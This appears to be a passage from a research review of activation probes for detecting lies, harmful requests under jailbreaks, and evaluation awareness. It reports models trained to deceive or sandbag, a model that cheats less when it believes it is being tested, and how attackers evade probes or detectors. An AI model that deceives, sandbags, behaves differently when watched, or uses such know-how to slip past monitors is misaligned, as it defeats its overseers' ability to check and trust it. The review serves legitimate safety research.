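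Mixing more kinds of lies into the training data may not help. In Moustafa and colleagues' tests, the full DolusChat mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was never the best training set. On Gemma-2-27B, a logistic probe on sparse autoencoder features did about as well as one on ordinary activations, or slightly worse.

### Four hypotheses about how models encode deception

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) looks for the cause of such failures in the geometry of the activations. It tests four hypotheses on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

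| Hypothesis | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Deception lies along one direction | One dimension gives an AUROC of only 0.61–0.80 | Rejected |
| It occupies a subspace of several dimensions | No significant dimensions in any domain, but five or more together recover the signal | No significant subspace; many weak features instead |
| It occupies a cone, as refusal may | None in the paper's abstract | None in the paper's abstract |
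| The probe only measures the model's uncertainty | Correlation of at most 0.454; removing uncertainty changes the AUROC by at most 0.004 | Rejected |

Many weak features can combine into a strong lie detector, which may explain the seemingly contradictory evidence on the second hypothesis. Suppose each of 25 independent features separates lies from honest answers by 0.4 standard deviations. One feature alone gives an AUROC of Φ(0.4/√2), or 0.61. Their sum separates the two groups by 0.4 × √25 = 2 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.92.

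That sum is itself a single direction, and so is the score of any linear probe. The paper's linear probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on unmodified test data, so a single direction can separate lies from honest answers there. The rejection of the first hypothesis more plausibly means that the most prominent dimension alone is not enough, and that a probe has to combine several weaker ones. Different training data could then easily lead to different combinations.

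The same probes performed much worse when the style of the text changed. Adding varied styles to the training data raised the average AUROC on unseen styles to between 0.979 and 0.983 in both the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter models. The paper attributes the fragility to narrow training data, not to a limit of linear probes. But a change of style is milder than a change in the kind of lie, and the paper also confirms that probes fail to transfer between domains.

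### Training text that the model did not write

Researchers train many deception probes on off-policy text, which the model did not write itself, such as a false statement they place in the assistant's turn. The model may process that statement differently from a lie it composes.

Von Klinski and colleagues' results on Llama 3.3 70B suggest that this isn't the main problem. If it were, probes trained on a model's own lies should transfer better, and the results don't fit that pattern. The table compares four probes on the default assistant's true answers and the personas' false ones.

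| Training text | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the persona's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied true and false statements, some with an instruction to answer incorrectly | 0.980 | 0.976 |
| Supplied true and false statements only | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Supplied facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| The model's own honest and deceptive answers, followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |

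The best probe was trained only on text supplied to the model, while performance dropped most for the probe trained on the model's own lies. Training on text the model didn't write can therefore be good enough, and training on its own text doesn't guarantee transfer. The comparison doesn't show how much it matters who wrote the text, because the probes also differ in their topics and in the token they read. The two best probes were both trained with instructions that don't reveal which statements are true, whereas the other two could learn to detect an instruction to lie.

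Nathalie Kirch and colleagues studied more directly how probes are affected by who wrote their training data in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2026), which covers probes for eight kinds of model behaviour. Deception probes lost the most accuracy when the domain of the data changed. The domain can change even if the model wrote all the training and test data, so training on the model's own (on-policy) text would not be enough to prevent this loss.

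Off-policy data carries its own risk if honest and deceptive texts come from different models. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, tested sandbagging detectors that read an embedding of the text (a vector summarising it). The detectors caught 89% of cases when the data mixed several models, but only 2% when a single model had written both honest and deceptive answers, because they had learned to recognise which model wrote the text. These detectors did not read the activations of the model under test, but a probe could make the same mistake.

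### Lies told under pressure

Another possibility is that the lies in earlier tests were too artificial, because they came from synthetic datasets or from models that researchers had trained to deceive. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings for *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. Most of the lies were on-policy, meaning that the models generated them themselves. In one setting, a model playing chess reads in its system prompt that its developers will delete it if its rating gets too high, and then picks a worse move. In others, models agree with a user's mistake or deny knowing something they had stated earlier.

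Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie, rather than training probes on activations. Training on half of the lie types raised the AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half, the AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Larger models often did better without training, and Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts.

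Training fine-tuned detectors on the models' own lies therefore did not solve the problem. Transfer depended on how similar the lies were in surface form. Training on false denials of the ability to handle ASCII text improved detection of deliberately bad chess, where the model also pretends to be less able, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. The test was also partly contrived, since it involved a threat of deletion over a chess rating, and Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study deception in actual use.

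Cooney and colleagues tested activation probes on lies that models had learned through training. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen to produce 13 *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. One assumes that the user is female but denies having any information about the user's gender. Another deliberately gets mathematics questions wrong when they are in English. They trained new probes for each organism, so the model's weights stayed the same between training and testing.

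| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained lies | AUROC, prompted → trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe, trained on instructions | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The table shows two kinds of failure, poorer ranking and a threshold that no longer suits the scores. Goldowsky-Dill's probe still ranked lies above honest answers 75% of the time, but it did little better than guessing with a threshold set on ordinary chat. Part of the loss came from the threshold, as in the first section's example. A new threshold would recover some accuracy, though an AUROC of 0.75 is far below 0.91.

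To test whether the fine-tuning was responsible, Cooney and colleagues also gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret in a system prompt. Goldowsky-Dill's probe also did poorly on this model, with a balanced accuracy of 0.5, so it had trouble with this kind of lie without any fine-tuning. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, so its lower score on the fine-tuned model is probably due to the fine-tuning.

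Instructed lies do not seem to get harder to detect as models become more capable. Across 31 open-weight models, all the detectors tended to do better on the more capable ones, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. Cooney and colleagues did not measure this trend for trained lies. When they trained Goldowsky-Dill's probe on a more varied set of deceptive prompts, its median balanced accuracy on instructed lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

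### Selecting the components that transfer

A probe might fail in a new setting because it gave weight to incidental features, even if its training data also contained a general signal of deception. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to separate the general signal from the incidental features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained probes on Goldowsky-Dill's role-play data and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging.

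They first computed the *principal components* of the role-play activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. From the top 100 they chose a subset S and fitted a probe using only those components:

f(h) = b + Σ w_k (v_k · h), summed over the components k in S

Here v_k is a component and w_k is its weight. The weights always came from the role-play data. To find the best subset, Yoo and Skapars started with no components and repeatedly added whichever one most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the test domain. They then tested the chosen subset on other examples from that domain.

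The search needed only 8 to 15 components on average. A second method used no data from the test domain. Instead, a language model read the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, described how they differed, and rated how well that difference should generalise. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that received the highest observed rating in two separate runs.

| Test set | Ordinary probe | 19 components chosen by description | Best subset found with test labels |
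|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

A third test set, in which the model has to confirm its account of the insider trading, was uninformative because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874. Probes trained directly on the test domains, using the same 100 components, scored 0.936 and 0.950 on the two insider-trading sets and 0.869 on sandbagging. The components therefore contained the relevant information, but the ordinary probe had learned the wrong combination of them.

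The last column is weaker evidence for a general deception signal than it looks. Even if the probe learned nothing about sandbagging from the role-play data, about half of its 100 weights would have the right sign by chance, and a search that uses sandbagging labels could keep those and drop the others. Testing on new sandbagging examples wouldn't reveal this, because the selected components do separate sandbagging from honest answers. Repeating the search after shuffling the role-play labels would show how much of the improvement comes from chance. Only five components appeared in the best subsets for more than one test set, which also suggests that the search mostly found a different solution for each one.

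Selecting components by description avoids this problem. It closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the best subset on the insider-trading reports, but only 25% on sandbagging. Incidental features therefore explain much of the ordinary probe's failure on insider trading, but most of its failure on sandbagging remains unexplained. The study covers one model and one training set, and Yoo and Skapars did not test whether removing the chosen components changes the model's behaviour.

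Narrow training data explains more of these results than any other factor. Varying the style, separating truth from compliance and removing incidental components all improved transfer without requiring a new kind of probe. This explanation fits less well with the poor results on lies that models were trained to tell, because more varied training prompts have not yet been shown to help there.

### When is a false statement a lie?

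All of these scores depend on labels, and labelling a lie is harder than labelling a false statement. Under Cooney and colleagues' definition, a model lies only if it makes a false statement while believing it to be false. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may still believe that the sky is blue, may have come to believe that it is green, or may have learned the reply as a reflex that involves no belief about the sky. A lie detector should respond only in the first case.

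Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight models that researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. The researchers who made one set of sandbagging models noted that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". If a model doesn't hold the hidden belief, a detector that doesn't flag it as lying may be correct.

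A model that plays a company spokesperson and denies a safety recall might represent the denial as false, or as true within the role. The reversed truth directions left the same question open. Von Klinski and colleagues avoid it by defining a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant would consistently say. This definition gives clear labels and suits a monitor meant to protect users from false claims, but it also counts as lies statements that the model may not represent as false while playing the role.

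Even careful labels of lies are often wrong. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their candidate lies with full information about each case, about 25% of the labels changed. For *self-sycophancy*, in which a model judges a message differently if the message appears to be its own, 46% changed. Many of the original labels were based only on an answer changing under pressure, which can also happen at random.

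Cooney and colleagues audited the Liars' Bench questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity, the third row of the earlier table. Another model disputed the official answer for 34% of the responses labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. To see how much this could matter, suppose a detector ranks every real lie above every honest answer. If a share e₁ of the labelled lies are really honest and a share e₀ of the labelled honest answers are really lies, its measured AUROC is

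1 − (e₀ + e₁)/2

If every disputed label were wrong, this perfect detector would score 0.765. That is close to the ceiling of 0.75 to 0.82 for this dataset, but the match may be a coincidence, since the audit used Llama's responses and the ceiling comes from Mistral. A label can also be right when the official answer is wrong, because a model that believes that answer and gives a different one under pressure is still contradicting its belief.

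Mislabelling could account for many middling scores in this literature, but not for a score far below chance. By the same formula, a perfect detector would score 0.13, as the probe did on denials of hazardous knowledge, only if about 87% of the labels were wrong.

Cooney and colleagues checked their own model organisms for evidence of belief, both in their written reasoning and in their behaviour on unrelated tasks. They asked the model with the gender secret to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The versions based on Qwen 3.6 acted on the hidden belief in 78% of such tests, compared with 49% for a similar Liars' Bench model that assumes the user is male.

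Checking the written reasoning to confirm lies favours detectors that read that reasoning. A language model that read it had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies, far above any probe. More generally, confirming that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can confidently label a lie only if some existing method can expose it. A model whose beliefs no available method could reveal would therefore be left out of the test set.

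## Harm and refusal signals under jailbreak prompts

When a jailbreak succeeds, the model may no longer represent the request as harmful, or it may still do so and comply anyway. A probe for harm would catch only the second kind of jailbreak. Both kinds seem to exist, and which one occurs depends on the attack.

### Separating harm from refusal

In ordinary use, the harm and refusal signals are hard to tell apart because chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated them by comparing the last token of the request with the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. The model has read the whole request by either point. They chose these tokens because models refuse far fewer harmful requests without the formatting tokens, which suggested that refusal forms there.

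They first averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. Then they took the exceptions, harmful requests that it answered and harmless ones that it refused, and checked which average each was closer to:

s = cos(h, average of refused harmful) − cos(h, average of answered harmless)

At the last token of the request, the exceptions grouped by harm, so a harmful request that the model answered still looked like other harmful requests. At the last formatting token, they grouped by whether the model answered or refused, so the same request looked like the harmless ones. None of the requests used jailbreaks.

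The researchers note another possible explanation for the grouping at the formatting token. The model may have misjudged these requests, and the activations there may still represent harm. To test this, they computed a harm direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last formatting token. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, yet adding either one made models refuse harmless requests.

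The researchers then changed the task so that the model would use different words to report harm and to refuse. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, telling it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. The table gives the typical answers Zhao and colleagues report.

| Request | No steering | Harm direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
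| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the refusal direction favoured "No" even for harmful requests, as expected if it produces the wording of a refusal. If it represented harm, adding it should have favoured "Certainly". The harm direction changed the model's answer about harm. These results are better evidence than the grouping because they show that the two directions have different effects.

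### What different attacks suppress

Zhao and colleagues then tested three kinds of jailbreak: meaningless suffixes found by optimisation, persuasion, and fixed templates wrapped around the request. The refusal score fell for jailbreaks overall, but the harm score remained high for some. The researchers used the harm score to build a detector, Latent Guard. On persuasion attacks that had worked against Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify unsafe text. The harm signal was therefore still readable in all but about a quarter of these attacks. A single harm direction may also work better for some topics than others, since the researchers found that harm directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do.

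*HARC*, a follow-up by Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), compared attacks more directly. They computed the harm and refusal directions for Llama-3.1-8B from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and scored three kinds of successful jailbreak. They also computed a harm direction for the first 32 tokens of the reply by contrasting harmful replies with benign ones.

| Kind of attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Harm signal in the reply |
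|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewriting the request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

A harm probe on the prompt would catch only the first of these. In the second row, the model complied even though the refusal signal was present, which contradicts the claim in Chua and colleagues' summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. The choice of layer may explain this. Chua's team took these scores from layer 27 of 32 because harm and refusal are well separated there, whereas the two directions largely coincide at layer 12. But layer 27 is later than Arditi and colleagues' selection rule for refusal directions allows, so the signal measured there may have little influence on whether the model refuses.

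Rewritten requests may also get a low harm score because rewriting can make a request milder, in which case the lower score would be correct. Once harmful text is in the context, a probe can detect it, much as a separate classifier could. The strong signal in the reply therefore doesn't show that the model represented the harm from the start. A monitor can still use that signal to stop a reply that is already under way.

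Chua and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama and Qwen-2.5-7B so that harm and refusal signals would rise together, in prompts and in replies. This cut the average success rate of attacks by a factor of 4.67 in Llama and 4.75 in Qwen, without making the models refuse more harmless requests. The result fits the idea that jailbreaks exploit a gap between the two signals, but it doesn't show that closing the gap caused the improvement, because the training also taught the models to write refusals to harmful requests.

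Even when a model's harm signal survives an attack, strengthening that signal may not restore refusal selectively. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studies attacks that supply the opening words of the model's reply. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a monitor reading the harm representation caught every attacked harmful prompt with no false alarms. Adding the harm direction during the reply restored refusal of harmful requests to 71–83% at best, but the model then also refused 40–50% of harmless requests.

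### Comparing attribution graphs

Harm and refusal scores reduce the model's computation to two numbers. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, tried to compare more of that computation. An *attribution graph* shows which internal features influenced which others on one prompt. Each node is a feature, and the weight of each edge estimates how much one feature contributed to another. To get features for Llama-2-7B-chat, they trained *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but are trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input.

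They built graphs for 30 pairs of prompts, each with one harmless prompt and one attack, and matched the features that behaved similarly in both. Their most successful measure, *path rerouting*, follows chains of features through the graph. The strength A of a path is the product of its edge weights, and its rerouting score is

R = |A(attack) − A(harmless)| / A(harmless)

averaged over the 20 strongest paths in the harmless graph. If a path has edges of 0.5 and 0.4 on the harmless prompt, its strength is 0.2. If its strength rises to 0.5 under attack, R is 1.5.

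Only four of the 30 attacks succeeded. The table shows how each measure correlated with success in the main analysis of layers 0 to 5 and after Wagle and colleagues added ten more layers.

| Measure | Layers 0–5 | Layers 0–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall difference between the graphs | 0.210 | −0.119 |
| Features suppressed by the attack | −0.127 | −0.180 |
| New features under attack | 0.163 | −0.111 |
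| Path rerouting | 0.461 | 0.213 |

Only rerouting in the first six layers correlated significantly with attack success (p = 0.010, or 0.04 after correcting for four measures). The correlation was stronger (0.865) among ten attacks that lead from a harmless topic to a harmful one, but only three of those succeeded. Success was also judged from a very short sample of each reply. One reply counted as a success begins "As a responsible and ethical AI language". Wagle and colleagues say that it goes on to give technical content, but changing one or two labels out of four could change the correlation considerably.

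Wagle and colleagues blame the weaker result for 16 layers on poor transcoders in some of the added layers. But their own figures show that two transcoders in the main analysis, those for layers 3 and 5, capture only 21% and 44% of the variance. Rerouting scores from the two analyses were also essentially uncorrelated (−0.059) across the same prompts. On another 500 pairs with unrelated topics, 42 attacks succeeded, but the rerouting score was zero every time because the two graphs shared no paths to compare.

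They also set the three strongest new features to zero in each of the four successful attacks, and the model still did not refuse. They conclude that the attack works through many features at once. That may be true, but these three features carried only about 15% of the new activation, and they may not have been the ones that made the attack work.

A bigger problem is that the unattacked prompt in each pair is harmless, so safety features are unlikely to be very active on it, which leaves little for the attack to suppress. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that jailbreaks bypass safety features instead of suppressing them. A better pair would be a plain harmful request that the model refuses and a disguised version of the same request that it answers. Zhao's and Chua's comparisons include plain harmful requests, so they are more informative about suppression despite their simpler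 methods.

### Do harm detectors recognise disguised requests?

Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether a probe can learn to recognise harmful requests in general. In March, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that simple linear probes did so almost perfectly. In September, *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues) argued that such probes learn the surface features of their training data.

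Smith and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders would help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent whether or not the model refused. They trained probes on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training examples included harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, some with one of four jailbreaks added, and ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They also included harmless tasks that contain harmful text, such as counting the words in it. The final test had 3,850 examples from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks.

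The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on data like its training set and 0.999 on the new data. A probe restricted to a single SAE feature could not fit the training set. A probe with about 20 features could fit it, but did worse than the linear probe on new data.

Wang and colleagues used a simpler method from earlier work. They trained a linear classifier on the last layer's activation at the last token, using Alpaca as the harmless data and a single dataset as the harmful data, and then tested it on datasets not used in training. The table shows the percentage of prompts classified correctly for two of their seven models.

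| Model and harmful training set | Same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, BeaverTails | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BeaverTails | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |

None of these test prompts was a jailbreak. The classifiers failed on plain harmful requests that merely came from somewhere else.

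In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the classifier flagged a smaller share of the harmful HarmBench prompts than of the harmless Dolly prompts, so it must have ranked the prompts poorly. A shifted threshold could also have lowered the scores, because each test set contains only harmful or only harmless prompts, but it could not have caused this reversal by itself.

To find out what the classifiers had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure. A request about making a bomb became one about making bread. Classifiers that had been almost perfect on the originals labelled only 8% to 37% of the altered requests as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the altered requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases also reached 84% to 100%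 on the original datasets, so a high score there doesn't require a representation of harm.

The instructions given to GPT-4o also asked for replacements that sound or look like the original words, so some of the altered requests may have been nonsense. This weakens the test a little, but the recovery after rephrasing still suggests that phrasing is the main cue.

When Wang and colleagues asked the same language models whether prompts were harmful, the models classified them with at least 96.5% accuracy. The models can evidently work out which requests are harmful, although the question may prompt them to do so. When a model is not asked, its activations at the last token may not distinguish harmful from harmless prompts as clearly.

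Smith and colleagues' data suggests why the conclusions differ. Early on, they noticed that one of the best features for separating their two datasets responded to question marks. Alpaca contained questions, but HarmBench contained only instructions. They removed this cue and several others, such as brackets at the end of a prompt, before training the final probes. A classifier trained on harmful questions could learn the opposite rule, that questions are harmful, and would then classify HarmBench's instructions as harmless. This might explain the 0% in the table, though Wang and colleagues did not test for it.

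| | Smith and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful training prompts | Plain and jailbroken | Plain |
| Harmless prompts with harmful wording | Included in training | Only in tests |
| Formatting cues | Removed where found | Left in |
| Measure on new data | AUROC | Accuracy at a fixed threshold |

The studies are compatible if a direction for harmful intent exists but ordinary training data does not distinguish it from other directions. This is the identifiability problem from the first section. Smith and colleagues' result doesn't show that a probe trained only on plain harmful requests would recognise disguised ones, because their training data included four disguises. Although their test set is large, it contains only two new jailbreaks, so the 0.999 is only weak evidence of how well the probe would work on others.

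### Sparse autoencoders and new combinations of concepts

Smith and colleagues had expected SAEs to do better than linear probes on unfamiliar data, since a probe that uses only a few meaningful features has fewer chances to pick up accidental cues. The SAEs did not do better, partly because they lose information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on activations rebuilt by the SAE, its AUROC was about 0.002 lower on familiar test data but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on new data. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap between single-feature probes and the linear probe.

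They acknowledge that their comparison slightly favours the linear probe, because they had used SAE features to find the question marks and clean the data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods can also reveal such flaws in a dataset. They tested SAE probes on many tasks and under difficult conditions, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the paper, reports that the probes did not consistently beat standard methods. SAEs are popular partly because their features are supposed to be the model's own concepts. If they were, features chosen on one dataset should have worked better on another.

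Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that the fault lies in how researchers train SAEs and not in the idea of sparse features. They start from *superposition*, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. If z lists the strength of every concept and each column of W is one concept's direction, the activation is

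h = Wz

with more entries in z than in h. Concepts then have to share dimensions and interfere with each other. A linear probe adds up a contribution from every active concept. Suppose that a harmful request contributes 2 to its score, that the threshold is 1, and that the model's concept for computer code happens to contribute −1.5. If the training data never combined the two, nothing would have corrected this, and a harmful request disguised as code would score 0.5 and pass.

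A nonlinear method can recover concepts from fewer dimensions than a linear one if only a few concepts are active at once. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that when 100 of a million concepts are active, recovering them takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. A typical activation has around 4,096 dimensions. These estimates leave out constant factors, so they indicate only the rough size of the difference.

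SAEs are nonlinear, but they too had trouble with new combinations of concepts. In experiments on artificial data with known concepts, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained SAEs on some pairs of concepts and tested them on pairs that had never occurred together in training. An SAE finds the active features with a fixed encoder fitted to the combinations in its training data. Replacing the encoder with a separate search for each input did not solve the problem, but the search worked almost perfectly when it was given the true concept directions. The SAE had learned the wrong directions, and no method yet learns the right ones when there are many concepts.

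Their evidence from real activations is more limited. A search with learned directions beat standard SAEs on all eight datasets they tried with Gemma-2-2B. Their theory also predicts that linear probes will fail on new combinations, but Smith's probe hardly failed. The prediction and this result can be reconciled because the estimate of 20,000 dimensions is for recovering every concept, and Smith and colleagues needed only one. Smith and colleagues' training data also combined harmful intent with several disguises, so the probe could have learned to ignore them.

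### Average accuracy and a deliberate attacker

All the tests so far measure how a detector does on a fixed collection of prompts. For an ordinary change of regime, such as a new group of users, that is a reasonable estimate of future performance if the collection resembles what they will write. An attacker chooses prompts *because* the detector fails on them. If fail(x) is 1 when a harmful prompt x gets past the detector and 0 otherwise, the two quantities are

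average case: the mean of fail(x) over prompts x from a distribution D

worst case: the maximum of fail(x) over all prompts x the attacker could write

An average of 0.001 implies a maximum of 1, since some prompts must have succeeded. Whether any prompt could succeed would be uncertain only if the average were exactly zero, and then only for prompts outside D.

Repeating an attack helps even if the attacker learns nothing from each attempt, for the same reason that false alarms accumulate over a long input. If each attempt has an independent 0.001 probability of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 10% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. Making the detector ten times as accurate would cut accidental failures to a tenth, but an attacker could make up for it with ten times as many attempts. An attacker who learns from each failure would need fewer attempts. The optimised attacks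 that broke refusal more easily when Qwen3-8B had tools were searches of this kind, and Kramár and colleagues warn that their probes for Gemini offer little protection against attackers who adapt.

Unusual activations can reveal an attack. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which breaks and then rebuilds a jailbreak detector based on internal signals, measures how far a prompt's activations lie from those of normal prompts. Prompts with an optimised suffix had a median distance of 7.1, compared with 2.7 for both plain harmful and harmless prompts. The separation is clear, but these attacks were not designed to keep the distance small. An attacker who knows about the check can search for prompts that also pass it.

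Training a model against a probe can also make the probe unreliable, since the model may learn to lower the score without changing the behaviour.

A detector with a known failure rate can still make attacks difficult. The prompt has to both evade the detector and get a useful answer, which lowers q. At q = 0.001, an attacker sets off about 999 alarms on average before the first success, so a company that suspends accounts after a few alarms would stop most searches early. This protection disappears if the attacker can search on a private copy of the model and detector, where no one sees the alarms.

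## Internal signs that a model knows it is being tested

Nearly all the evidence on lies, jailbreaks and agents comes from tests. If a model internally represents that it is being tested and acts on this, the findings may hold only in tests. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, or *deployment*. It is *verbalised* if the model mentions the test in its answer or written reasoning. Otherwise, only the model's activations or behaviour can reveal it.

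*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less often when told that its task was part of a benchmark. The experiment used a *honeypot*, a scenario that tempts a model to misbehave, in this case by cheating on a task. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs with the original prompt, and in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The result comes from one environment, and peralice describes it as tentative.

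Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it takes a situation to be real, and never when it takes it to be a test. If it recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 5% of real situations for tests, it will misbehave in 1% of tests and 9.5% of real situations. If a probe for misbehaviour were trained on those tests, all of its positive examples would come from runs in which the model took the test to be real, and most of its negative examples from runs in which it recognised the test. The probe could therefore learn to detect whether the model takes a situation to be real, and would then raise false alarms throughout real use.

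Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognised that it was being tested. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the company says it does not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations of that kind.

### Does a probe detect the test or its style?

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for evaluation awareness in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probe that generalised best came from very simple prompts in which a user asks whether the model knows it is being evaluated and the assistant answers yes or no. The probe is the difference between the average activations at the two answers. On a public set of test and deployment prompts, it had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction,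 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for a count of special characters.

The researchers then applied the probe to four sets of prompts that test for deception. It classified 100% of the insider-trading prompts as tests, 94% of the sandbagging prompts and 81% of the role-play prompts, but only 37% of the short, more realistic prompts in the fourth set. The first three sets resemble the scenarios that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used for their lie detectors, so those detectors may score well only in situations that look like tests. Transcripts in which the assistant deceived someone also tended to look more test-like than honest ones. If that pattern is real, a lie detector could score well partly by detecting tests.

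These percentages depend on a threshold that Nguyen and colleagues set using other prompts. The probe's errors suggest that it responds to style, since some of the real user requests it misclassified as tests were maths questions like those in benchmarks.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) used a language model to rewrite real user prompts as benchmark questions, in order to separate a prompt's style from its purpose. The table shows the share of prompts that two probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as tests.

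| Prompts | Probe trained on rows 1 and 3 | Probe trained on all four rows |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real user prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real user prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to detect the layout of a benchmark. Rewriting the user prompts in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect.

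The second probe may not detect testing either, despite its apparent success. All of Devbunova's deployment prompts, rewritten or not, came from one collection of user chats, and all the test prompts came from elsewhere. The probe could have learned to recognise the content of that collection, because Devbunova held out individual prompts rather than whole datasets. The opening line of an everyday dialogue also contains little to suggest a test.

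Nguyen's probe avoids this problem in its training data but not in the public set used to score it, where the tests are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real requests. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reports that a direction with no information about evaluation recovers a substantial part of the published scores on this set.

Noël also kept the task text fixed and tried 36 combinations of the surrounding sentences that announce a test or real use. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for different wordings. Whether larger models seemed more aware of tests also depended on the wording. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and probe score was +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82 for three of the combinations.

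Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, are more optimistic about probes. When they reworded the prompts in the public set, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy at saying whether it was being tested fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. The probe could still be detecting a difference in subject matter, which rewording would probably leave in place.

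### Steering a model whose deployed behaviour is known

Even a probe that reliably detects when a model represents being tested would not show what the model would do if it mistook a test for real use. If a model misbehaves when its activations are steered away from that representation, the steering may have shown how the model behaves in deployment, or it may have damaged the model. For an ordinary model, researchers have no independent way to tell which happened.

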